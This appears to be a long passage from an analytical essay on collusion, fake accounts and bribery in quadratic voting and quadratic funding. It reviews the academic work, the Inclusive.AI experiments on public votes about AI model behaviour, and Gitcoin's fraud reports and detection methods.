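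Weyl's favourable verdict is partly a comparison with other methods that economists have proposed. Under the best known, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each voter states how much money the result is worth to her and pays only if her answer alone changes it. Two voters who both name enormous sums can get their way for free, because removing just one of them would not change the result. Weyl considered ordinary voting more resistant to collusion than quadratic voting in some respects and less so in others. In his examples of votes where people are unsure how opinion is distributed, quadratic voting lost at most 5%, while majority rule usually lost more than 10%.

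In the published version of the analysis, Weyl concluded that the temptation to cheat or the reaction of other voters deters collusion "except on a very large scale". Like his estimates for fake identities, this conclusion is not fully proven.

These figures apply poorly to a vote on model behaviour rules, because voters with a fixed budget cannot respond to a plot by buying more votes. The electorate would also probably be much smaller than California's. In Weyl's model, the number of colluders who can hold together despite cheating grows with the fifth root of the number of voters, and the number needed against a wary public grows with its two-fifths power. Scaling down to 1,000 voters reduces "nearly 100" to about 12 and "about 1,000" to about 15. A group of 15 is not hard to assemble, though these estimates are rough because Weyl derived the growth rates for large populations.

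### Groups that hold together without a pact

Weyl assumes that colluders calculate what is best for them and cheat when they would gain from it. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, doubt that real voters behave like this. Suppose the result of a large election is worth $10,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. In theory, she should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025. If she were that calculating, she would not bother to vote. People vote mainly out of duty, pride or social pressure, and Kaplow and Kominers expect them to choose how many votes to buy for similar reasons. Many would probably pay a round sum such as $1 for one vote.

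Even if only a quarter of voters did this, they would far outvote the rest. In an election with a million voters, 250,000 people who each cast one vote would make any single vote so unlikely to decide the result that a calculating voter would buy only about 0.04 votes. The other 750,000 voters would cast about 30,000 votes in total.

Real influence would lie with people who can tell others how much to spend. If a religious leader asked followers to spend $10 on an election, about what they might put on the collection plate, each would cast 3.2 votes. If other voters bought only 0.005 votes each, followers making up a few percent of the electorate could decide the result. If most people instead paid $1 for one vote, the followers would matter only in close contests.

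Kaplow and Kominers argue that Weyl's safeguards would not stop such groups. A believer who has promised to spend $10 is unlikely to back out, because she would feel guilty and might lose standing with people she cares about. The groups grow in number and size as the electorate grows, so their influence need not shrink. When the groups cast many more votes, calculating voters conclude that their own votes matter less and buy fewer, whereas Weyl relies on them to buy more. Opinion polls would not help much, because they sample too few people to detect a few extreme colluders, who would also have a strong reason to lie.

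Kaplow and Kominers base the argument on everyday observation rather than data, and they call parts of it speculation. An equal-credit ballot also removes the problem of how much money to spend, but voters must still decide how to divide 100 credits among 25 unfamiliar rules. Many people would welcome a recommended ballot from an organisation they trust. A group that issued one could produce the coordination that a trade requires without any promises between individuals.

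Long ballots create another opportunity for manipulation. Kaplow and Kominers point out that if everyone expects an outlandish proposal to fail, nobody may want to waste votes opposing it, and a small organised group could get it through. If voters do use many votes to block such proposals, they have fewer left for the questions that matter to them. Anyone who can add proposals could exploit this by filling the ballot with them.

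An organised group can also gain simply by turning up. Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, modelled elections in which turnout depends only on the direct burdens and rewards of voting. They had argued in their earlier paper that higher turnout is not necessarily more representative, and that the result depends on whether these burdens and rewards differ between the two sides. In an online vote open to volunteers, campaign groups can easily create such a difference by sending their members a link.

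### When trading is ordinary politics

Defenders of quadratic voting can reply that much of this is normal in a democracy. Parties are coalitions of people with different priorities, and legislators support each other's bills. A trade union doesn't cheat anyone when it backs an environmental group in return for its support on wages.

Voters also gain from trading votes under ordinary voting. Suppose four voters each have one vote on each of four rules, and each cares about only one rule, a different one for each voter. Each rule gets 1 vote from the group if they vote only on their favourites, and 4 if they all support each other. This is a fourfold gain, compared with a twofold gain under quadratic voting. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, acknowledges in a later correction that larger groups gain from trading votes under both systems. The post originally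 suggested that a voting bloc's advantage stops growing under ordinary voting once all its members vote and are well informed, but keeps growing under quadratic voting because a larger bloc has reason to buy more votes.

The reply is convincing for open alliances, because a voter can see who belongs to them and what each side is getting, and can organise against them. But trading has a different effect when the ballot already measures how strongly people feel. Under majority rule, a legislator who cares intensely about one bill cannot show it on the ballot, so she promises her vote on other bills to get it passed. Weyl himself suggests that this bargaining partly makes up for the weakness of majority rule. Under quadratic voting, she can already cast more votes on the bill she cares about, so if she also trades, the total exaggerates how strongly people feel. Four passionate voters who organise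 a pact get 20 votes for each of their favourites, while four equally passionate voters who do not know each other get 10.

The comparison with coalition politics fails altogether when someone pays for votes. In a coalition, every member gets support for an outcome she wants. A person who sells a vote may have no opinion about the rule, and the buyer may be a company that is not entitled to vote. Influence then depends on money, which giving voters equal credits was supposed to prevent.

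### Discounting people who act together

Some designers have tried to fix the formula itself by giving less weight to people who usually support the same things. Most of this work began with quadratic funding, where collusion can be very lucrative. If two people each give $1,000 to a sham project they own, the formula sets the project's total funding at $4,000. They get back their own $2,000 plus another $2,000 from the sponsor.

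In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a limit on how much any two people can gain. For two donors, the funding formula can be written as

(√c₁ + √c₂)² = c₁ + c₂ + 2√(c₁c₂)

The last term is the subsidy. With more donors, every pair adds a term like it. Buterin multiplies each pair's subsidy by

M / (M + S)

where S measures how much the two donors have in common. To get S, the organiser takes √(c₁c₂) for every project that both support and adds up the results. M is an amount of money that the organiser chooses. When two people have little in common, S is small and they keep nearly the full subsidy. As S grows, their subsidy approaches 2M but never reaches it.

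If M is $10, the two owners of the sham project get $19.80 instead of $2,000, and they could not reach $20 even if they gave a million dollars each. Two strangers who each give $1 to one project keep 91% of their subsidy. For a group of k colluders, the limit is k(k − 1)M, so ten of them can take at most $900, but 100 can take up to $99,000. The discount therefore limits what each pair can gain, but large groups, or people with many fake accounts, can still gain a lot.

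In the discussion below the proposal, one participant objected that people who always support climate projects because they care about climate change would look like conspirators. Buterin conceded that his formula "discriminates against genuinely strong preferences" more than the original does. But he thought this was often desirable, since close-knit groups already have other ways to organise and need less help than people who rarely cooperate. Another participant suggested applying the same idea to voting, so that people who had voted alike in past polls would have less influence in the next one.

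Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) showed in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that friendship alone can distort quadratic funding. The original proof assumes that donors care only about their own benefit. If even one donor also cares about someone else's benefit, the formula overfunds a project. In their example, two people would benefit from one project and one person from another, so the first should get more money. But the third person has many friends, who donate to her project for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project takes the entire subsidy, although nobody has conspired or lied.

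Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, introduced a set of formulas that take such relationships into account. The one that platforms have adopted, connection-oriented cluster matching, treats a group of connected people much like a single donor. It sorts donors into groups, and a project's total is

F = C + 2 × Σ √(A × B)

where C is the sum of all donations and Σ means adding up the terms for every pair of groups. A is the weight of one group's donations in that pair, and B is the weight of the other's. Normally, a group's weight is simply the sum of its members' donations. If a donor belongs to several groups, the formula divides her donation among them. If she also has ties to the other group in the pair, it counts only the square root of her donation. Two people in the same group add nothing to each other's subsidy.

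The next table applies this to four donors who give $25 each. The last column treats the donations as ballot credits and takes the square root of the total. When the voters are strangers and all vote the same way, the result is the ordinary quadratic vote count.

| Relationship between the four people | Project's total | Equivalent votes |
|---|---|---|
| All strangers | $400 | 20 |
| Two pairs with no ties between them | $200 | 14.1 |
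| Two pairs in which everyone has ties to the other pair | $120 | 11 |
| All in one group | $100 | 10 |

In the trade among four voters, each favourite received 25 credits from each voter and got 20 votes. If the organiser knew that the four voters formed one group, the discount would reduce this to 10 votes, the same as without the trade.

The formula would also cut the votes of an honest community. If 100 members of a patients' association each spent 25 credits on a rule about medical advice, they would have 500 votes under ordinary quadratic voting but only 50 if treated as a single group. The formula would do little against vote buying, because someone who paid 100 strangers from different groups to spend one credit each would still get all 100 votes. It also works only if the organiser knows who belongs to which group, and people who lose influence by revealing their ties have good reason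 to hide them.

### Results where platforms used the discount

Gitcoin has used the method most. Miller and colleagues reported in 2025 that 89% of Gitcoin's funding rounds had used it in the year and a half since its introduction, distributing just over $4 million. Of the eight volunteer round managers they interviewed, six complained that the original formula tended to reward the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". The interviewees clearly preferred the new method for distributing money. In simulations where donors cared about one another, it produced more total benefit than the original formula.

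This is good evidence that the people who run the rounds like the method, but it comes from the method's designers and a small number of interviews. High adoption does not show how much collusion the method prevented, because nobody knows how much there would have been without it. Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results* reports that the method and a second tool together produced what the organisers believed were their most Sybil-resistant results so far. It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from the method alone.

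A round for climate projects showed how the discount can hurt real communities. Gitcoin's *GG21 CCN Climate Solutions Retrospective* reports that, in tests in two earlier rounds, the discount made the amounts projects received more similar, so the organisers combined it with the original formula. They were also proud that the projects in their community supported one another and worked together, which is the sort of pattern the discount penalises. In a thread reposted as *Connection-Oriented Cluster Matching*, Gitcoin said that the method works best for large, diverse communities and that it was trying to make the method fairer to new and niche projects.

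Giveth, another donation platform, adopted the method after six rounds with the original formula, hoping for better protection against fake accounts and larger rewards for cooperation between different kinds of people. Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model* (2024) uses it to discount votes instead of donations. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) proposes it for public decisions in general, including those about AI alignment.

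A vote on model behaviour rules would first need a way to decide who is connected to whom. Gitcoin can study how its donors are connected, but a first public vote would have no voting history to draw on. The organiser would have to either infer ties from the ballots, which would penalise people for agreeing, or ask voters about their lives. Plurality Network, a volunteer group, does the second in an experimental tool that adjusts quadratic votes for people's workplaces and political ideologies. Under a rule like that, a nurse's vote on how a model should give medical advice would count for less if other nurses at her hospital had voted the same way.

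## Experiments with quadratic ballots, including votes on AI behaviour

How well these attacks work depends partly on how widely honest voters spread their credits and whether they understand the ballot. The experiments closest to a vote on model behaviour rules are two studies on Inclusive.AI, a platform that university researchers built with a grant from OpenAI.

### How Inclusive.AI worked

Participants signed up with an email address, and a service called Web3Auth created a blockchain wallet for each of them. They discussed the topic with a chatbot, then with one another, and finally voted. The researchers issued voting tokens to the wallets and ran the votes on Snapshot, a voting platform for DAOs.

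The wallet signed each vote. The signature proves which account cast it, but a person with three email addresses could have three accounts, each with a valid signature. The researchers controlled who took part by recruiting, screening and paying the participants. In *Inclusive.AI*, their original report on the first study, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues acknowledged that multiple accounts and bots could sway a decision. They left identity checks for later versions.

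Both studies had four conditions, combining two voting methods with two ways of distributing tokens. Participants divided their tokens among the options. Under weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, each person's votes for an option equalled the square root of the tokens they put on it. Either all participants had the same number of tokens, or 20% of them, representing early adopters, had 80% of the tokens. Quadratic voting is an equal-credit ballot when everyone has the same number of tokens and a token-weighted ballot under the 20/80 split.

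In a group of 25 with the 20/80 split, five early adopters would each hold 16% of the tokens and the other 20 people 1% each. Under weighted voting, the five would control 80% of the votes. Under quadratic voting, if everyone put all their tokens on one option, each early adopter would cast four times as many votes as an ordinary participant, so the five would have half the votes. But if each early adopter could spread their tokens over 16 accounts, the five would again control 80%.

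### The first study: stereotypes in generated images

The first study, now mainly of historical interest, was about how OpenAI's image generator DALL·E should respond to a prompt such as "A nurse helping a CEO", for which it might draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. The study had 183 participants according to the original report, but 177 according to the version published in March 2026, *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026). The first round had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and the second had blind people living in the United States. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, Facebook and direct messages, and gave each a $40 gift card for about an hour's work.

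The ballot offered four options: keep the current model, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests. The table shows the average percentage of tokens that participants put on each option.

| Round and condition | People | Keep model | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
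| 1: quadratic, equal tokens | 26 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| 1: quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| 1: weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
| 1: weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| 2: quadratic, equal tokens | 20 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| 2: quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| 2: weighted, equal tokens | 18 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| 2: weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

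The original report states that the voting configurations "led to different winning outcomes". Its table of averages does not support this. The table covers only the first round, in which tracking preferences had the highest share in all four conditions. In the second round, adding tags led in three conditions, and tracking preferences led in the fourth, weighted voting with the 20/80 split. When everyone held equal tokens, the same option led under weighted and quadratic voting in each round.

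Average token shares can rank options differently from vote totals. If everyone has 100 tokens, one voter who puts all of them on option A gives it 10 votes, while two voters who put 49 each on option B give it 14 votes, although B has received fewer tokens. The averages also count all voters equally, although early adopters hold far more tokens under the 20/80 split. The official results, charted in the original report, could therefore have different winners from the table. If the winners did differ between groups, that would still be weak evidence about the voting method, because each group consisted of about 25 different people.

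Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the voting method changed how people divided their tokens. In the first round it apparently did (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time if the method had no effect). Participants put about 15% of their tokens on using more user information under quadratic voting and 27% under weighted voting. The result was no longer significant (p = 0.11) when the researchers allowed the effect to depend on how they had distributed tokens to participants. In the second round, the effect was not significant in either test (p = 0.37 in the simpler one).

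These figures probably understate the uncertainty in the first-round result. Participants in each condition talked in their own forum before voting, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group, but the test treats participants as independent. Because each condition had only one forum per round, the effect of the ballot is hard to separate from the effect of the discussion.

The shares in the table also do not add up to 100%. In the first round, they total about 87% on average under quadratic voting and 93% under weighted voting. Some people may have left tokens unspent, or the averages may include people who did not vote. Rescaling the shares to 100% leaves the gap on user information about the same size, so missing tokens do not explain it.

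### The second study: how a model should interpret political video

The second study, which Sharma, Potter and colleagues published in *Aligning AI with Public Values* in 2025, dealt with a more contentious subject. The 114 participants, all US adults who used generative AI, read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate and voted on how such interpretations should change. The researchers recruited them through the online platform CloudResearch and paid them $30 each. Voting was open for 48 hours.

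The next table again shows average percentages of tokens.

| Condition | People | Keep model | More specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8 | 43 | 15 | 26 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12 | 33 | 22 | 31 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 12 | 39 | 19 | 29 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14 | 40 | 19 | 24 |

"Provide more specific facts" led in all four conditions, though only narrowly in the quadratic group with unequal tokens. The abstract says voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but the paper's significance tests for the methods concern participants' opinions of the process, not how they divided their tokens. The table suggests that a clear favourite tends to win under either method.

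The choice of options may have mattered more. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports in its appendix that the first draft of the ballot included "Context-Aware Adaptation" and "Advanced Modality Integration Technique". After a pilot, the researchers replaced these with plainer options, including the one about specific facts that later led everywhere. Nobody was trying to rig the vote, but the change shows how much power whoever drafts the ballot has, even without fake accounts or bought votes.

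Some people may also have bunched their tokens, putting most of them on one option. In the quadratic group with equal tokens, the share of tokens put on specific facts varied much more from person to person than in the other groups (a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, against 23 to 27). Some people probably put nearly all their tokens on it while others put few. Bunching makes sense when only one option can win, because a voter who puts 25 tokens on each of four options casts 5 votes for each, which doesn't help any of them beat the others. But the other quadratic group did not show the same pattern, so it may be due to chance.

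### What participants thought of the methods

Much of both studies concerned whether people found the process fair and democratic. In the first, participants rated quadratic voting 0.39 points higher than weighted voting for fairness on a five-point scale, but lower for participatory democracy and civil liberties. OpenAI's *democratic inputs to ai grant program update* reported the favourable part, that people considered methods more democratic and fair when they capture strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say.

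In the second study, however, participants rated the voting process highest on average (4.17 out of 5) for quadratic voting with the 20/80 split and lowest (3.89) for quadratic voting with equal tokens. Equal tokens did better on some individual questions, including how much political equality participants felt.

These ratings are useful to an organiser who wants people to accept the result, but they are little evidence of whether anyone manipulated the vote. Survey participants reported whether they agreed that the vote was "free and fair", and someone who had unknowingly lost to 20 fake accounts could sincerely have agreed.

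Neither study held a one person, one vote ballot, although both published papers also state that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than such a ballot would have. The closest comparison was weighted voting with equal tokens. The first study also never had a minority and a majority voting together, because each round drew on a single underserved population.

### What an attacker could have done

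A rough calculation shows how exposed such a vote would be without controlled recruitment. Suppose each of the 29 members of the second study's equal-token quadratic group had 100 tokens. On average, they put 43 on the specific facts option. That option would get about 190 votes if everyone put exactly 43 tokens on it, but about 125 if 43% of them put all their tokens on it and the rest put none.

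An attacker would get 10 votes from each account that put all its tokens on another option. Between 13 and 20 extra accounts would therefore have beaten the most popular option, even without support from any real participant. In the weighted group with equal tokens, 11 accounts would have been enough. Quadratic voting thus offers slightly more protection here, because honest voters lose less by splitting their tokens, but someone could create 20 email addresses in an afternoon.

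The experiments gave participants no reason to manipulate the vote or collude. Participants received the same payment whichever option won, and the result did not bind OpenAI or any other developer. Some doubted that developers would act on it. The researchers did not invite anyone to open extra accounts, buy votes or form a pact. Participants talked before voting and could have agreed on a plan, but even if none did, that would not show how people would behave with something at stake.

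The ballot also ruled out the kind of vote trading discussed earlier. Two voters can trade only if each can gain from it, and this ballot had four options competing on a single question. A ballot of 25 separate rules would create many more opportunities to trade.

Because participants were recruited and paid, the experiments also avoided the uneven turnout that Kaplow and Kominers describe in real elections. The second study gives a slight indication of how turnout might affect an open vote. Republicans appeared to favour specific facts less than Democrats did and a feedback loop more, although neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

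### Exaggeration, simple rules and misunderstanding

Other experiments show more about how people use such ballots, but they too tested mostly sincere voters. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, evaluated quadratic voting as an alternative to the rating scales common in opinion surveys. A rating scale lets respondents exaggerate by marking every issue as extremely important, which a credit budget prevents.

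Quadratic voting does not prevent selective exaggeration. Suppose a voter supports four rules equally and expects three to pass comfortably. She can spend all 100 credits on the fourth and cast 10 votes for it, twice as many as if she had divided her credits evenly. To the organiser, she would look like a passionate supporter of one rule with no opinion on the other three. She breaks no voting rule and needs no accomplice, but she does need a good idea of how others will vote, which she could get from running totals published during the vote.

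In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2018) used questions on which people had real political opinions. They recruited two samples of Californians through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked about four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. One sample is too small to show how often a voting method changes results, so they repeatedly drew simulated electorates from the responses, producing two sets of 10,000 multi-question elections.

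The discussion paper *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* compares majority voting with quadratic voting and with storable votes, which let people save votes from one decision and add them one for one to their votes on another. It reports that both alternatives let minorities win some of the time and produced more total benefit than majority voting. Quadratic voting did best on average, but it also led to more minority victories that reduced total benefit. The paper reports that these results held under different plausible rules of thumb for voting.

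This is encouraging evidence for quadratic voting among people who vote independently. But minorities win more often under quadratic voting even when nobody cheats, and some of those wins are mistakes. A surprising win by a small group would therefore be poor evidence of fraud, and an organiser could take a manipulated result for an honest one.

*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that participants in laboratory tests cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, but did not follow the strategy that theory predicted for perfectly calculating voters. The total benefit still came remarkably close to the prediction. This suggests that ordinary voters can take the strength of their preferences into account without working out the chance that each vote will be decisive. The experiment is only indirect evidence about quadratic voting because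 it did not use quadratic prices.

Weyl's safeguards against collusion depend on voters noticing a threat and adjusting their votes by roughly the right amount. People who follow a simple rule, such as putting most credits on their favourite, may do well in an honest vote but fail to respond to an organised group.

Misunderstanding could add to the problem. After a quadratic voting pilot on spending proposals in Harlem, RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* reported a clear need for more voter education and a better interface. The organisers, who promote quadratic voting, advised treating the results of any new public voting procedure as potentially unrepresentative until they were confident that the whole public understood it.

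One of their examples was a message warning people that they still had credits left. Leaving a few credits unspent is fairly harmless, since a voter who spends 90 of her 100 credits on one rule casts about 9.5 votes instead of 10. She makes a bigger mistake if she thinks that putting 50 credits on each of two rules would give her half as many votes on each as putting all 100 on one. She would actually get about 70% as many. If this mistake leads her never to spread her credits, she gives up votes that a well-briefed member of a campaign group would use. Clear instructions from the organiser would narrow the group's advantage.

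### Ballots cast by language models

The original Inclusive.AI report raised the possibility of using language models to simulate voters. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues considered it very hard to suppress a black market in votes among people, but noted that an organiser could prevent simulated voters from trading with one another. This would remove one form of collusion, but anyone who could change the model or its instructions could then alter thousands of ballots at once without persuading or paying any voters.

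*Generative AI voting* tested how well models can stand in for voters, using data from the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and from a 2023 vote on local spending in Aarau, Switzerland. For the Aarau vote, the models received information about individual voters' backgrounds and attitudes. The study found that the models' choices were inconsistent in ways linked to the ballot format, such as choosing one option, approving several or distributing points. Fair methods of combining votes were resilient to these errors. These results may not carry over to quadratic ballots, on which a model would also have to judge how strongly a person feels about each rule and divide the credits accordingly.

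## What happened in Gitcoin's funding rounds

Donors and project owners on Gitcoin had far more to gain by cheating than participants in the Inclusive.AI experiments did, because they could make money from it. Gitcoin's main programme, Gitcoin Grants, held short rounds in which people donated to projects, mostly open-source software for the Ethereum network. Sponsors supplied a matching pool, which Gitcoin divided among the projects by quadratic funding. A project owner who donated to her own project through enough accounts got her donations back along with a share of the pool.

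Gitcoin's first round, in February 2019, had 200 donors and a matching pool of $25,000, according to *gtc retrospective* (2026) by Kevin Owocki, Gitcoin's founder. Round 15, in September 2022, distributed $4.4 million, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*.

### Seven rounds of flagged accounts

The table covers rounds 9 to 15. The round 9 figures come from a brief that Gitcoin (2022) wrote when the round closed in March 2021. (Gitcoin's website now dates several older posts to August 2022, so the table uses the dates of the rounds.) Danilo Lessa Bernardineli of BlockScience, a firm that worked with Gitcoin on detection, covered the next four rounds in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 10* (2021) and its sequels on rounds 11 (2021), 12 (2021) and 13 (2022). Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* and *GR15 Fraud Report* cover the last two rounds and fill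 some gaps for earlier ones.

| Round | Date | Accounts flagged as fake | Share of accounts | Share of donations | Share of fake accounts estimated from human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | March 2021 | 1,995 | 17% | 16% | – |
| 10 | June 2021 | 1,270 | 9% | 10% | 36% (94 accounts reviewed) |
| 11 | September 2021 | 853 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| 12 | December 2021 | 8,100 | 28% | 22% | 16% or 26% |
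| 13 | March 2022 | 2,071 | 12% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 | June 2022 | 16,073 | 36% | 27% | 22% |
| 15 | September 2022 | 9,176 | 23% | 33% | – |

For round 12, only the higher estimate includes accounts that Gitcoin had already excluded from matching. The 36% figure for round 10 deserves little weight because it comes from a note that Bernardineli added months later, without explaining how the 94 accounts were selected.

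The share of flagged accounts varies between 5% and 36%, but much of the variation comes from changes in detection. Between rounds 13 and 14, the number of flagged accounts rose almost eightfold. The human reviews suggest that the number of fake accounts rose about fourfold, from roughly 2,450 to 9,900. The rest of the increase occurred because the system flagged too few accounts in round 13 and too many in round 14.

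### How much money the flagged accounts moved

Gitcoin had a fairly clear measure of the damage in rounds 9 to 11, which it called the "fraud tax". Suppose two projects share a pool of $100. The formula gives them $60 and $40 with the suspicious accounts included, and $50 each without them. If Gitcoin pays each project the higher of its two figures, it spends $110. The extra $10 is the fraud tax, and it equals the amount the suspicious accounts shifted from one project to the other.

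In round 9, the fraud tax was $33,014, or 6.6% of a $500,000 matching pool. Gitcoin reported 1.7% because it counted the donations as well as the pool. The tax fell to $14,395 in round 10, about 2% of the pool, and to $5,787 in round 11, or 0.6%. In each round, the flagged accounts' share of donors was much larger than the share of the pool they redirected. Many of them scattered small donations over popular projects, which is probably why removing those donations barely changed each project's share of the pool.

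Gitcoin paid the fraud tax in round 9 because it had more flagged accounts than its reviewers could check and did not want to punish people based only on an algorithm's output. Fifteen community volunteers, called stewards, approved the plan, and the total payout rose to $533,000. Projects that had benefited from fake donors kept the money. Gitcoin says it also began to switch off matching for accounts that a human reviewer had judged to be fake, though projects still received those accounts' donations.

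The dollar figures for later rounds are less useful. Gitcoin reported that it had "mitigated" a fraud tax of $879,000 in round 14, but that is the total the excluded accounts donated, not the matching funds they would have diverted. A table Gitcoin published after round 15 lists the same item as $337,000. For round 15, Gitcoin reported a fraud tax of $285,000 without showing the calculation.

According to Gitcoin, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 each because of the exclusions in round 15, and 68 gained more than $1,000 each. Some of those 68 almost doubled their match. Gitcoin read this as a sign that a few bad actors were diverting money from many projects.

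### Project owners with fake donors

Splitting a donation among fake accounts pays better in quadratic funding than splitting tokens does in quadratic voting. If an owner divides M dollars equally among n accounts, her project's total is

(n × √(M/n))² = nM

so $100 spread over 25 accounts counts as $2,500. When each account's votes are the square root of its tokens, splitting tokens over 25 accounts multiplies the owner's votes by only √25, or 5. In practice, a limited pool and caps on each project's match reduced the gain.

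In round 15, Gitcoin uncovered what it called a "GO Sybil Ring" (GO apparently stands for "grant owner") of 33 projects with about $250,000 in total matching. That amount is nearly five times the combined fraud tax of rounds 9, 10 and 11, although some of the projects may also have had real donors. Gitcoin said its investigations saved more than $150,000 in the main round and another $100,000 in side rounds.

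Earlier attempts were cruder. In round 9, one user submitted several projects under the same name, and another opened multiple accounts without disguising them. Staff rejected the projects and deactivated the accounts.

### Bots hoping for free tokens

Many fake donors were trying to qualify for free tokens, not to influence how the matching pool was divided. Cryptocurrency projects sometimes give tokens to early supporters, which is called an airdrop, and some had used Gitcoin's public donation data to choose the recipients. This gave people a reason to donate from as many addresses as possible.

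In round 9, Gitcoin noticed accounts sending small donations from many Ethereum addresses, probably with a script. It removed those donations from its data feed so they would no longer qualify anyone for an airdrop. The practice grew anyway, and Gitcoin blamed it for a large part of the accounts flagged in round 14.

These donors still affected the results because they favoured projects that seemed likely to issue a token. Some project owners encouraged them. Gitcoin found that some influencers had taken money to predict that a project would reward its donors.

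Gitcoin prohibited donating to the same project from several accounts. Someone who chased airdrops with a single account did not break this rule, but their activity could look much like a bot's to a detection model. Gitcoin acknowledged that some flagged users were simply new, and it automatically restored accounts once they had built up a richer history, which a patient attacker could presumably also do.

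Because of the airdrop hunters, Gitcoin's figures overstate how many fake accounts a vote on model behaviour rules would attract, since answering a ballot would not normally earn anyone free tokens. The figures also understate the harm the average fake account would do in such a vote, because somebody who opened accounts to win it would use them all to support the same result.

### Rewards for real donors

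A project owner could also reward real people for donating. Donations on a blockchain are public, so the owner could see who had given, without asking for proof, and send them tokens afterwards. Gitcoin pointed out that this transparency makes such bribes workable.

Some projects openly promised tokens to their donors. Others only hinted, such as Minerva, which mentioned on its donation page that it would soon have a token. In *Bribery/Quid Pro Quo*, Gitcoin said it would remove a project from matching if there was "smoking gun" evidence of an explicit offer, and would leave cases of hinting to a community process.

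Maskbook, an already well-funded company, released a token in February 2021 and gave some to everyone who had supported it in earlier rounds. It still had an active project on Gitcoin at the time, so anyone donating in round 9 could reasonably hope to receive tokens too. After people objected, Maskbook voluntarily stopped accepting matching money.

In round 14, Lenster, another project, handed out digital badges while donations were still open. Users reported a noticeable jump in its donations, but Gitcoin had not yet analysed the case when it published its brief. Gitcoin had previously allowed a different group to give donors a membership token, reasoning that only existing members could receive it. After round 15, Gitcoin's fraud team was still asking for a clear policy on badges and on special roles in chat groups.

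*Rethinking FDD*, a critique named after Gitcoin's Fraud Detection and Defense team, objected that the team had treated a round without fake accounts as ideal, which overlooked bribes and deals between founders and donors. The criticism seems right, so the percentages in the table don't measure how common these bribes and deals were.

Two owners can also reward each other. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) works through the simplest case. Each owner has c dollars, gives half to her own project and gives the other half to her partner's. Each project then receives two donations of c/2, and its total is

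(2 × √(c/2))² = 2c

so each owner doubles her money. If only one of them keeps the bargain, her own project receives just the c/2 she gave it, and she has lost the other half. In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the vote trades described earlier. But Gitcoin's projects could return round after round, and their owners could look up whether a partner had paid.

Larger rings can survive more cheating. If n owners each spread c dollars evenly over all n projects, each project receives a total of nc dollars when everyone complies. A member who complies still profits if more than 1/√n of the ring does so, which is half of a ring of four but a tenth of a ring of 100. These returns assume the matching pool never runs out. When it does, every project's match shrinks and collusion becomes less attractive.

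Gitcoin relied partly on people reporting collusion. A ring that recruits real people has to approach them, and any of them can report it. Users filed around 35 reports in round 8, according to *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022).

### Communities that looked like conspiracies

People who work together often fund each other's projects for honest reasons. Jiajia and colleagues gave Commons Stack and Metagame as examples, both communities of many small groups that collaborate closely. Their donations overlap much like those of a colluding ring. Gitcoin also let users donate to a ready-made list of projects with one click, and everyone who used the same list would look coordinated.

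By round 9, Gitcoin was using Buterin's discount for pairs of donors who support the same projects. It applied the discount separately within each project category, so the discount did not cover overlap between categories. The DROPS Foundation had one project in the applications category and another in community work, with many of the same donors. After a public dispute and discussions with the founders, Gitcoin switched off matching for one of the two projects. The documents do not suggest that the donors were fake or that anyone had paid them.

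In a reply to Owocki's retrospective, someone who had tried to raise money on Gitcoin for ICDevs.org, a group building software for a rival network, described the opposite problem. Most of the group's supporters did not normally use Ethereum, and the fundraiser felt that the matching formula penalised them for being outsiders. This is one person's recollection, with no figures to check it against, but it is plausible because real newcomers who arrive together and back one project can look like a fake crowd. Campaign groups that brought their members to a vote on model behaviour rules would also risk being mistaken for fake voters.

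### How the detection worked

Gitcoin used human reviewers, fixed rules and a machine-learning model to flag accounts that looked fake. Reviewers judged a sample of accounts, and staff turned recurring patterns into rules. The model learned from the reviewers' decisions and the rules, then judged the accounts that neither had covered. Of the 16,073 accounts flagged in round 14, 641 came from reviewers, 6,074 from the rules and 9,358 from the model.

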